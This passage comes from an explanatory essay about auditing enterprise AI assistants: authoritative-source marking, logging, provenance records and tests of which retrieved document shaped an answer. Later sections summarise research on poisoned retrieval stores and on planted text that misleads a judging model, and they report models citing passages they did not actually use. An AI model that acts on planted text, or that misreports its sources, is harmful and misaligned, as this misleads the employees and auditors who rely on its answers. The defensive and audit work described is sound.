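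The presumption still stood in March 2026. A House of Lords amendment would have abolished it and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged the evidence, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

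Stricter rules seem workable. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal courts still function in France, Germany and India, which have such rules. He cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

The withdrawn amendment would be a sensible model for a company's assistant. The assistant could rely on the accounting system for routine questions, because demanding proof of every figure would make it useless. But once a branch manager disputes a shortfall, the assistant should stop presenting it as established. A director who asks whether the branch is short should learn that the manager disputes the figure, and someone should test the accounting system before the company acts on that figure. Without such a rule,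 the director might get the shortfall from a source marked as authoritative, while the manager's emails about faults rank too low to appear.

### Publishing a position and hiding a disagreement

A reasonable objection to much of this is that companies have long published official positions through press offices, annual reports and staff newsletters, and nobody expects them to print the opposing case alongside. Greene would accept part of this argument, since he holds that a corporation may decide whether to open its records, and that its archivist should argue for access but respect the decision. Marking an official statement as authoritative could be seen as using newer software to exercise the same right.

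The objection largely succeeds for rules, since the company's position on parental leave is the rule. It also succeeds when the assistant presents a team's report as that team's position, as in "The operations team puts the outage at 40 minutes," because the employee knows whose figure it is and can look for another.

Silently lowering the rank of contrary documents is different, because the director is then affecting what employees think the search has covered as well as stating an opinion. Employees know that the company wrote its staff newsletter, but when they ask an assistant that searches the company's files, they may reasonably take "40 minutes" as the best answer those files support and assume that no other figure exists because none appears.

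Every ranking puts some documents below others, and no company could announce each decision, so disclosure has to focus on cases where it matters. One test is whether the designation would still serve its purpose if employees knew about it. The leave policy passes, since the assistant can openly say that it gives priority to the signed policy. The outage report fails if the director marked it so that nobody would notice the log, because an answer that included both figures and the name of the team that chose between them would defeat that purpose.

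The test needs an exception for legitimate secrecy. A company investigating a harassment complaint, for example, may have to hide even the existence of certain files. It should restrict who can open them and keep the assistant from giving a confident answer on the subject. The assistant can reply "I can't answer questions about this," which reveals less than the files would and doesn't mislead anyone about what they contain.

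### Signs an outsider could check

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of someone deliberately misusing source designation inside an enterprise AI system. Grok's instruction concerned the web, and Horizon was an accounting program. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because victims would see ordinary answers with working links, and companies seldom publish their settings.

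An auditor, union representative or regulator could look for signs of such misuse, usually with an ordinary employee's account and some saved documents. Logs of designation changes would make this easier.

| Sign | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant document exists but the assistant never finds it | Search the original system directly and compare the results | The company is fixing permissions, or the index is out of date |
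| An answer changes without a new document to explain it | Ask the same questions every week and keep the answers and links | The vendor updated the model or the ranking |
| The current text differs from earlier copies with the same date | Compare it with emailed copies, printouts or board minutes | Someone corrected a typing error |
| A rule picks out documents by their conclusion | Ask to read the assistant's standing instructions | Someone wrote a clumsy rule against known false claims |
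| A team's marked reports err in its favour | Compare them with evidence the team doesn't control | The team's measuring method has a flaw |
| Accusations rise sharply after a new system arrives | Compare yearly numbers before and after | The system detects wrongdoing that people used to miss |

The last sign was visible in the Post Office case. Mayer Brown's figures work out at more than 50 convictions a year from 1999 to 2015, compared with about eight a year over the previous 11 years. Most of those earlier convictions also came after Horizon's introduction. A rise that large was a good reason to have someone independent test the software before relying on it in another prosecution, even though it could have meant that Horizon was catching thieves who had previously escaped.

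Errors that all favour one side can be informative even in small numbers. Suppose independent logs later show that 12 of the operations team's outage reports were wrong, and that all 12 understated how long the outage lasted. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction and independent of one another, the chance of all 12 being understatements would be (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000. But honest mistakes may share a cause. If the duty officers start timing only when a customer complains, every report will understate the outage without anyone intending it. The auditor would need to ask how the officers time outages before accusing anyone. Meanwhile, the company has enough reason to take the authoritative mark off the reports.

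## What must be recorded to reconstruct an answer

Suppose that on 7 July 2026 an employee asks the assistant how long parental leave is, and it answers "16 weeks". The employee starts leave on 2 November, returns to work on 22 February 2027, and only then learns from a colleague that the entitlement was 20 weeks. The personnel office asks the assistant the same question and gets "20 weeks".

The AI may answer the same question differently now even if the employee remembers the July answer correctly. In the 230 days since July, someone may have moved the old policy, the vendor may have replaced the model, or an administrator may have changed which sites are marked authoritative. Asking again tests only the current system, so an auditor needs records from July to find out what happened then.

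### What the auditor needs

| Item | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|
| The question and any earlier messages | Did the employee ask about their own leave, or about a colleague's leave in 2024? |
| The employee's permissions that day | Could the employee open the March policy? |
| The version of each document in the index | Did the wiki page already say 16 weeks, or did someone change it later? |
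| The designations in force | Did the search favour the personnel site on 7 July? |
| The ranking scores | Did the March policy just miss the cut-off, or did the search not find it at all? |
| The text sent to the model | Did the model receive "20 weeks" and ignore it? |
| The model version and standing instructions | Did a later update change the answer, and had anyone told the model to avoid certain sources? |
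| The answer and citations, as displayed | Did the assistant answer "16 weeks", or did the employee misread it? |

The text sent to the model is probably the most useful item to record. If it includes the 20 weeks, the search worked and the error came from the model. If it doesn't, the auditor should look at the index, the permissions and the ranking. A list of file names is much less useful, because the system may have opened the March policy but sent the model only a clause about notice periods.

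Copilot can take up to 72 hours to reflect a change to the authoritative sites, so a record of the designations on a given date may not match what the search applied. If an administrator removed the personnel site's designation on 5 July, the search may still have applied it on 7 July. The best evidence would be the weight the search software actually used for each document, saved with the answer.

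The record also needs to include what the employee saw on screen. In Asböck's test, the trust label appeared in Copilot Search but not in Copilot Chat, so whether an employee is right that a source "was marked as official" could depend on which one they used.

### The leave answer as a PROV record

PROV is a standard for describing where something came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it on 30 April 2013, and Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, lists audit trails among its uses. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines the three core parts of the model. Entities are things, such as a policy, a passage or an answer. Activities use entities and produce new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for an entity or activity.

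Suppose the wrong answer came from the old signed policy, which was still on the personnel site when an administrator marked that site as authoritative. The chain might look like this:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the personnel site, 22 June | Request from the head of personnel | Designation | Administrator, acting for the head of personnel |
| Index the old policy | Old policy | Passage giving 16 weeks | Indexing program |
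| Search, 7 July | Question, indexed passages, designation | Ranked passages | Search program |
| Write the answer, 7 July | Question, ranked passages, standing instructions | "16 weeks" | Language model |

PROV also records derivations, which link an entity to the one it came from. Here they lead from the answer to the passage and then to the old policy, which is roughly what a citation shows. The designation isn't on that path, because none of the answer's wording came from it. An auditor who follows only the derivations will miss the administrator's decision, so they also have to check what else each activity used.

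The last column matters when people assign blame. PROV lets a record state that one agent acted on behalf of another. Without the words "acting for the head of personnel", people might blame the administrator for someone else's choice.

A company can build on existing software such as prov, a Python library that implements W3C's PROV model. A PROV record can still be false, so the model includes "bundles", which let people record where the provenance records came from. An auditor could use a bundle to check whether the search program wrote an entry on 7 July or an administrator wrote it after the complaint. Even an accurate record shows only that the AI received the passage. A separate test is needed to determine whether the passage caused the answer.

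### Paradata and the reasons for a decision

The chain above shows that an administrator marked the site but gives little idea why. Archivists call some of this missing information paradata. The InterPARES Trust AI project, which studies AI in archives, defines paradata as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information resources, and about the people who carry out those procedures.

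Reconstructing an answer takes more than explaining the algorithm. An explanation of July's ranking might show that the old policy scored 0.70 × 1.0 = 0.700 and the March policy 0.66 × 1.0 = 0.660. The employee could check that arithmetic and still not know why the site had a weight of 1.0, whether anyone had checked it for old policies before setting that weight, or how to object. *Paradata*, published by AIIM, an association for information managers, says paradata should help people justify and contest an AI's output as well as explain it. It also asks what information will be available to someone who disagrees with an outcome and seeks redress.

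Suppose the administrator tried 30 questions before marking the site, and the answer to the leave question got worse. The calculation would be the same whether or not the administrator noticed, but the test results and the administrator's notes would show which was the case. That could matter a great deal in deciding who was at fault.

RIMPA (2025), a body for records professionals, recommends using paradata throughout an AI system's life. A memo from the June launch wouldn't show why someone changed a weight in August. Jenkinson's worry about officials writing with history in mind applies to paradata too, because an administrator who has to enter a reason in a form may choose one that will look good to an auditor. It helps to keep the original request and test results as well as the stated reason.

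### What Microsoft's logs contain

If a company has auditing turned on, Microsoft automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Copilot. The record's documented fields include only some of the items on the auditor's list.

| Item | What the Copilot audit record contains |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | An ID for each message, but not the text |
| Permissions | The user's identity, but not what they could open |
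| Documents | Name, address, type and confidentiality label, but no version number |
| Designations | No field |
| Ranking scores | No field |
| Text sent to the model | No field, only a list of resources Copilot accessed |
| Model | Name, version and provider |

The text of the question is stored outside the audit log. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* directs administrators to Content Search for it, or to an activity viewer in the company's data security tools. Permissions are harder to recover. The audit log records when someone is added to a SharePoint group or has a file shared with them, but the auditor would also need a full list of permissions from an earlier date as a starting point.

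Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records from December 2023 that show how little an entry can contain. One, from a use of Copilot in Word, has no model details and an empty list of accessed files. The open document appears in a separate "Contexts" field, so an auditor who searched only the accessed files would miss it. The other record names a model, "DEEP_LEO", but gives no version.

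Current Copilot audit records may be fuller, since Microsoft has improved them before. The field for accessed resources was empty until an update in spring 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024).

### Whether Microsoft records changes to authoritative sites

Microsoft's documentation doesn't settle whether the audit log records when someone marks a site as authoritative. A version of *Audit log activities* from before the feature's launch includes events for renaming a site or changing a sharing policy but, unsurprisingly, none for this.

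SharePoint's change history reports look more promising because they show what changed, when, and who initiated it, according to Microsoft's *Track site actions or organization setting changes*. The site report covers changes to site properties and includes "all site actions" by site administrators and SharePoint administrators. The authoritative mark is a site property, so changes to it should appear in the report, although Microsoft doesn't list it by name.

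A company can find out by marking a test site and running a report, which takes a few hours. It should try both ways of applying the mark, because only Global Administrators can use the new menu in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, and the description of the report doesn't mention that role. The company should also check whose name appears, because the audit log attributes some SharePoint actions to a system account, "app@sharepoint", instead of the person who started them.

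These reports go back at most 180 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to save them. It can also use a Microsoft command to retrieve the list of marked sites and save a copy every day. The list is limited to 100 sites, so each file would be tiny. Daily copies wouldn't show who made a change, and they would miss a mark that someone applied and removed between two copies, but the auditor could use them to check whether the personnel site was on the list on 7 July.

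### OpenAI and Guru

OpenAI's Compliance API lets companies export data from ChatGPT Enterprise. The API became part of a logging platform in December 2025, according to an update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The older interface is "state-based", which presumably means it returns data as they are when requested. The platform adds records of events, which companies export within minutes as files that nobody can alter. If an employee deletes a conversation, an event file the company has already exported should still contain it.

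Unalterable files are good protection against an administrator tampering with the evidence, but they can't supply details the system never recorded. A buyer should therefore ask whether the files contain the retrieved passages and their scores.

Guru's Quality Log records the software's decisions to verify documents and its reasons for them. But an agent's owner sees only the entries for sources they have permission to view. If the owner can't open the personnel folder, they won't see decisions about the signed leave policy. An auditor therefore needs wider access than the owner has.

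People can correct the software's decisions only one at a time, so the auditor should note when each correction took place. Answers given before a correction may have relied on the wrong mark.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The duty probably does not cover an assistant that only tells employees how much leave they have, but it would probably cover the personnel office's use of the same assistant to screen job applicants.

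Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets fairly general logging requirements. Logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention ranking scores or retrieved passages. It sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use, the reference database checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A workplace assistant could usefully follow that example by recording which index it searched.

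*Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, so the company may not have to preserve ranking scores that a vendor keeps on its own servers and doesn't share. The European Commission's summary of the provision, also titled *Article 26*, adds that employers who use such a system at work must notify affected workers and their representatives.

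These duties may not apply to many existing systems for years. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new text on EUR-Lex, its legal database, applies the rules to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the start date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's CV-screening tool from 2026 could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely. It is less clear whether the tool would stay exempt if the vendor replaced the underlying model every few months, because people may disagree about whether that is a significant design change.

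The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order operators of AI systems under its direct supervision to keep the data and documents it needs to check compliance. Such an order can stop routine deletion once an inquiry begins, but it can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs aren't enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than from a single output. Suppose a personnel officer approved the employee's return date after glancing at the assistant's answer. The logs might show a correct question, a cited source and a working model, but not whether the officer thought checking the policy was their job.

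Archival guidance favours keeping less, since the National Archives of Australia sees little value in most prompts and chat logs. But a company following this guidance could have discarded the leave answer, which looked trivial in July and became evidence in February. Companies could instead keep every record for a limited time, and keep it longer if someone uses the answer in a formal decision or disputes it.

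### Privacy, cost and how long to keep the logs

Detailed logs can harm the people they are meant to protect. An employee who asks about parental leave may not have told their manager about a pregnancy. An engineer who asks how long an outage really lasted may not want the operations director to know they asked. Even a log that omits the questions can reveal a lot, and Microsoft's schema marks file names and addresses as personal information.

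One compromise is to split the record. The technical part would contain document versions, source weights, ranking scores and the model version, and the company could keep it for years. The question and the employee's name would go in a separate store that fewer people could read and that would be deleted sooner. A random reference number would connect the two. This exposes much less than a single log that many administrators can read, but it isn't anonymous, because a rare question or a restricted file can identify the person who asked.

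Storing the passages behind each answer takes fairly little space. Suppose a company's 10,000 employees each ask ten questions a day for 250 days a year, and the model receives ten passages of 512 tokens for each question. At about four bytes per token, that is 20 kilobytes per answer and roughly 500 gigabytes a year. The company could instead save a 32-byte hash for each passage, which would take about 8 gigabytes a year, plus one copy of every version of every passage. This also keeps the text of confidential files out of the logs. But if the company deletes its only copy of a passage, it can't recover the text from the hash.

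The time limits are harder to get right. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, so the record of the July answer would expire around 3 January 2027, seven weeks before the employee returned to work. A six-month minimum like the AI Act's would have preserved it for only a few more days. According to OpenAI's Slack listing for ChatGPT, a company's administrators control how long data is kept, with a minimum of 90 days, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

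It would make more sense to base the retention period on how long people take to discover a mistake. An engineer given the wrong restart command finds out in minutes, but a prospective parent given a wrong answer may not find out for more than a year. Keeping every question that long would be intrusive, so the assistant could offer a receipt with the question, the answer, the versions of the sources it cited and a reference number. The company could then delete the employee's name after a few months, and an employee who had saved the receipt could still use it to find the technical record later.

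## Testing which source shaped an answer

The record of the July answer may show that the model received the old leave policy, the March policy and the wiki page, wrote "16 weeks" and cited the old policy. That doesn't prove the old policy produced the answer. The model may have taken the figure from the wiki page and cited the old policy because it contains the same number.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, the search for sources that caused the model to write it. An employee planning leave usually needs only a supporting source, provided the document is still in force. An auditor who wants to know whether the authoritative mark led to the mistake needs contributive attribution. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the belief that cited documents influenced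 the answer a "critical, unverified assumption".

### Checking citations against their sources

Some citations don't even support the claims they accompany. During the month-long pilot behind *EvidenT*, 55 Bloomberg employees asked an assistant roughly 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes invented plausible links, or cited a real document that didn't contain the claim, which the researchers call citation drift. In other cases it cited the right document, but readers struggled to find the relevant passage.

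The researchers then built a system that checks the evidence before the model writes the answer:

1. The search gathers documents from the company's internal systems.
2. A language model copies out the relevant passages word for word, with the address of each source.
3. An ordinary program breaks each passage into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many also occur in the cited document. If more than 70% do, it keeps the passage. If fewer do, it keeps only the matching part. If none do, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address, or drops the passage.
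4. The model writes the answer from the remaining passages, and the screen highlights the exact text behind each citation.

The researchers tested this on about 500 questions from the pilot.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited a document that experts had chosen, ordinary prompting | 52% | 73% |
| Cited a document that experts had chosen, EvidenT | 77% | 93% |
| Included a link the search hadn't returned, ordinary prompting | 31% | 18% |
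| Included a link the search hadn't returned, EvidenT | 0% | 0% |

The program in step 3 was needed because the two models gave the wrong address in 24% and 13.5% of cases when copying passages. The checks added about two seconds to a ten-second response. More than 200 employees later used the system for five months, and the rate of positive feedback was 28% higher than for the ordinary version, though other changes may have contributed.

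This is a good defence against invented links and misplaced citations. It doesn't help with the July answer, because the old policy contains "16 weeks" word for word and would pass. It is also designed for answers that stay close to the source text, so it is less suited to questions that require the model to combine or interpret documents.

### Citations added after the fact

A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this in *Cited but Unused* by changing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new value and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

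Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. A common automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support a claim, distinguished the two kinds of claim no better than chance.

The rates depend on the size of the change and on what the model already knows. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. With the standard change, the same model answered from memory 13.2% of the time if it could give the value without any documents, but only 2.9% otherwise. An internal leave figure would normally belong in the 2.9% group, unless it matched something common,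 such as a legal minimum. For company documents, the more likely problem is that the model used one passage and cited another.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a small edit to a passage can change which passage a model cites. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article was still available.

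This happened for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model by rewarding correct answers, and these did no better overall. The added words partly state the answer, so the new citation is more reasonable than it looks. But a model could, in the same way, switch its citation from the leave policy to a slide deck that quotes it.

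### Deleting a passage and asking again

The obvious test of influence is to delete a passage, run the question again and measure the change:

influence = probability of the answer with every passage − probability of the answer without this one

Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. An auditor can instead ask the question many times and count the answers, or compare the wording of the answers before and after. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score the change in wording and citations, then give each document one of four labels:

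| | Removing it changes the answer substantially | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In one example, every citation was correct, but one cited document had little influence and seven uncited documents changed the output. The method exaggerates such findings somewhat because it normally sets the threshold for influence at the median score, so about half of the documents count as influential by definition.

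The test also takes time, since each question requires 11 runs when there are ten documents. Faizan and Alharthi skipped this step when they evaluated all 7,405 of their questions.

### How copies hide each other

Deleting passages one at a time fails to reveal their influence when two of them contain the same information. Suppose the model answers "16 weeks" with a probability of 0.9 if it receives the old policy, the wiki page or both, and 0.1 if it receives neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other is still there. An auditor who tried each in turn would conclude that neither mattered, although deleting both lowers the probability to 0.1.

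Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents such as financial reports, which often repeat a figure in a chart, the text and a summary. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. Across four models, 41% to 56% of these answers stayed correct when the researchers covered the place listed as the source, but not when they covered every known copy. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough.

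Deleting all the copies shows that the answer depended on the information, but not which copy the model used. An auditor could get a clue by adapting Abbas and colleagues' method. In a test copy of the store, the auditor could change the old policy's figure to 17 weeks and the wiki's to 15, then see which figure the assistant gives. The auditor should also change the figure in any titles, because Abbas and colleagues found that overlooking titles had roughly doubled their measured rates. The copies would no longer agree, though, so the test couldn't show how much the repetition had influenced the July answer.

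### Testing combinations, and the cost

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an effect among everything that contributed to it. A passage's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the answer's probability, averaged over every possible order of adding the passages. In the leave example, whichever copy comes first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4.

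The scores add up to the total effect, and passages that contribute equally get equal scores. Six copies of the old figure would therefore get about 0.13 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents low scores for duplicates as an advantage because its goal is to reward authors for original material. An auditor should add the copies' scores together, or six passages that jointly determined the answer will each look unimportant.

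Calculating exactly how much each passage influenced an answer requires a run for every combination of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than a million for 20. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs much less computation because it scores once how well each source supports each key point. However, it appears to measure support more than what the model actually used.

ContextCite, developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests a random selection of combinations of sources. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the answer's probability based on which sources are present, and each source's weight in the formula is its score. In one example, it needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, while deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

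Randomly choosing which passages to keep works less well when many of them are copies. If there are six copies and each has a 50% chance of staying in, only one combination in 64 removes them all. A test of 32 random combinations therefore has a 60% chance of never removing all six. If the auditor already knows which passages are copies, deleting them as a group takes fewer tests and is more reliable.

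ContextCite also did no better than chance when Abbas and colleagues used it to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. It wasn't designed for that task, but an auditor could easily assume that it was.

### Tracing planted text

If someone has planted false text in the store, an investigator needs to find everything that contributed to the wrong answer. RAGForensics, a system described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), repeatedly retrieves and checks texts until it finds no more planted ones among the top results.

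*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a wrong answer a user has reported. It takes the texts that best match the question, five at a time, and has a model answer the question using only that group. It stops when half of the groups do not produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text by how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer, and uses the scores to split the texts into a suspicious group and an innocent one.

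Across five sets of questions and nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on powerful hardware and cost less than $0.0004 in model fees. RAGForensics did far worse against some attacks. For one attack, it missed 79% of the planted texts in one set of questions and 87% in another. It uses a language model to judge the texts, and planted instructions can mislead that model.

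In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to detect planted text before the model answers. Their method looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. At its most sensitive setting, it detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms for 13% of ordinary questions and 39% of questions where several honest passages supported the same answer. Company documents often agree in this way, so the false alarms could be a serious drawback.

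Planted text may be a single altered clause in an otherwise genuine policy. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) search for the responsible words by hiding parts of the passages and running the question again. Their method works without the model's internals but requires the exact text the model originally received and access to the store and the search system.

All these methods look for text that leads to a wrong answer, and a legitimate document can do that too. RAGOrigin would probably flag the old leave policy. Someone would still have to check whether an attacker planted it or the personnel office forgot to remove it.

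### Switching the designation on and off

Deleting passages can show which document mattered, but an auditor may also want to know what difference the administrator's decision made. The direct test is to ask the same questions with the authoritative marks on and off:

1. Choose 200 questions before anyone sees the results, mostly from those employees have really asked.
2. Keep the documents, permissions, model and standing instructions the same throughout.
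3. Ask every question twice with the marks on and twice with them off.
4. Count an answer as changed if it gives a different figure, instruction or conclusion, but not if only the wording differs.
5. Have independent reviewers judge every changed answer without knowing which setting produced it.

The question set that Sun and colleagues wrote for their synthetic company is a useful model. It includes questions the documents can't answer and lists the facts a correct answer must contain. For step 5, someone should also remove labels such as "From your organization", which would reveal the setting.

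Suppose 46 of the 200 answers change, or 23%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, which *EvidenT* also uses, gives:

0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 200) = 0.23 ± 0.058

The interval is about 17% to 29%. It applies to employees' questions in general only if the 200 are a fair sample of them.

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Each setting therefore needs two runs. If 10 of the 200 answers differ between two runs with the marks on, and about as many differ with them off, that leaves roughly 18 percentage points attributable to the marks.

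In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model cited all of the passages before they were altered and cited them 79% to 90% of the time afterward. Without the first result for comparison, the second could be misread as a large effect of the alterations.

Even a well-measured rate shows only how much the marks changed, not whether they helped. If all 46 answers went from wrong to right, the marks were a great success, and if all 46 went the other way, they did serious harm. The rate is 23% in both cases. The reviewers' judgments might look like this:

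| Type of question | Asked | Changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | No better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 80 | 24 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Facts and instructions | 80 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Past rules | 40 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 46 | 24 | 15 | 7 |

Overall, the marks corrected 24 answers and spoiled 15. This is weak evidence that they help overall, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the marks were equally likely to help or harm. The first row is much stronger evidence that they help with current rules. They may harm answers about facts and instructions, perhaps because news pages on marked sites now outrank the engineers' runbooks, but 13 answers are too few to be sure. The company could mark a smaller site that contains only current policies and repeat the test.

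The reviewers should also read a sample of the 154 unchanged answers. If the assistant says "16 weeks" in both settings, the mark did not fix the problem it was meant to.

Good reviewers may be hard to find because the personnel office, which knows the leave rules, may also have chosen the marked site. Pairing one of its officers with someone from records management or internal audit would be better. The two reviewers should expect to disagree sometimes. When Abbas and colleagues had three people judge whether answers came from the passages or from memory, each pair agreed only 75% to 81% of the time.

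### Who can run these tests

The table compares the work for 200 questions with ten passages each.

| Test | Model runs | Main access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one passage at a time | 2,200 | The saved passages and the model |
| ContextCite, 32 combinations | 6,600 | The same, plus answer probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | 204,800 | The same, plus answer probabilities or repeated runs |
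| Marks on and off, two runs each | 800 | Permission to change the marks |

The on/off test needs the fewest runs but the most human time. Two reviewers who each spend five minutes per pair on 46 pairs of answers would need nearly eight hours in total. In Microsoft 365, the tester must also wait for each change to reach Copilot. Ideally the company would use a separate test system, since removing the marks from the live one could give employees worse answers for several days.

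An administrator can switch the marks, but an internal or outside auditor should choose the questions and keep the results, because the administrator may want the marks to look successful. A vendor could run the test for many customers at once, but it would need each company's help to judge the answers. A union representative with an ordinary account can't switch the marks but could contribute questions and ask to see the results.

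None of these tests can find a rule that is missing from the index. If one factory has an unwritten agreement to give 22 weeks of leave, the assistant will answer "20 weeks" with the marks on or off, and the reviewers may accept it. The same can happen if the factory wrote the rule down but nobody connected its files to the index. Reviewers could find some of these gaps by asking the people who handle leave at each site.

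Even with the saved passages, nobody can properly rerun the July answer if the vendor has since retired the model.
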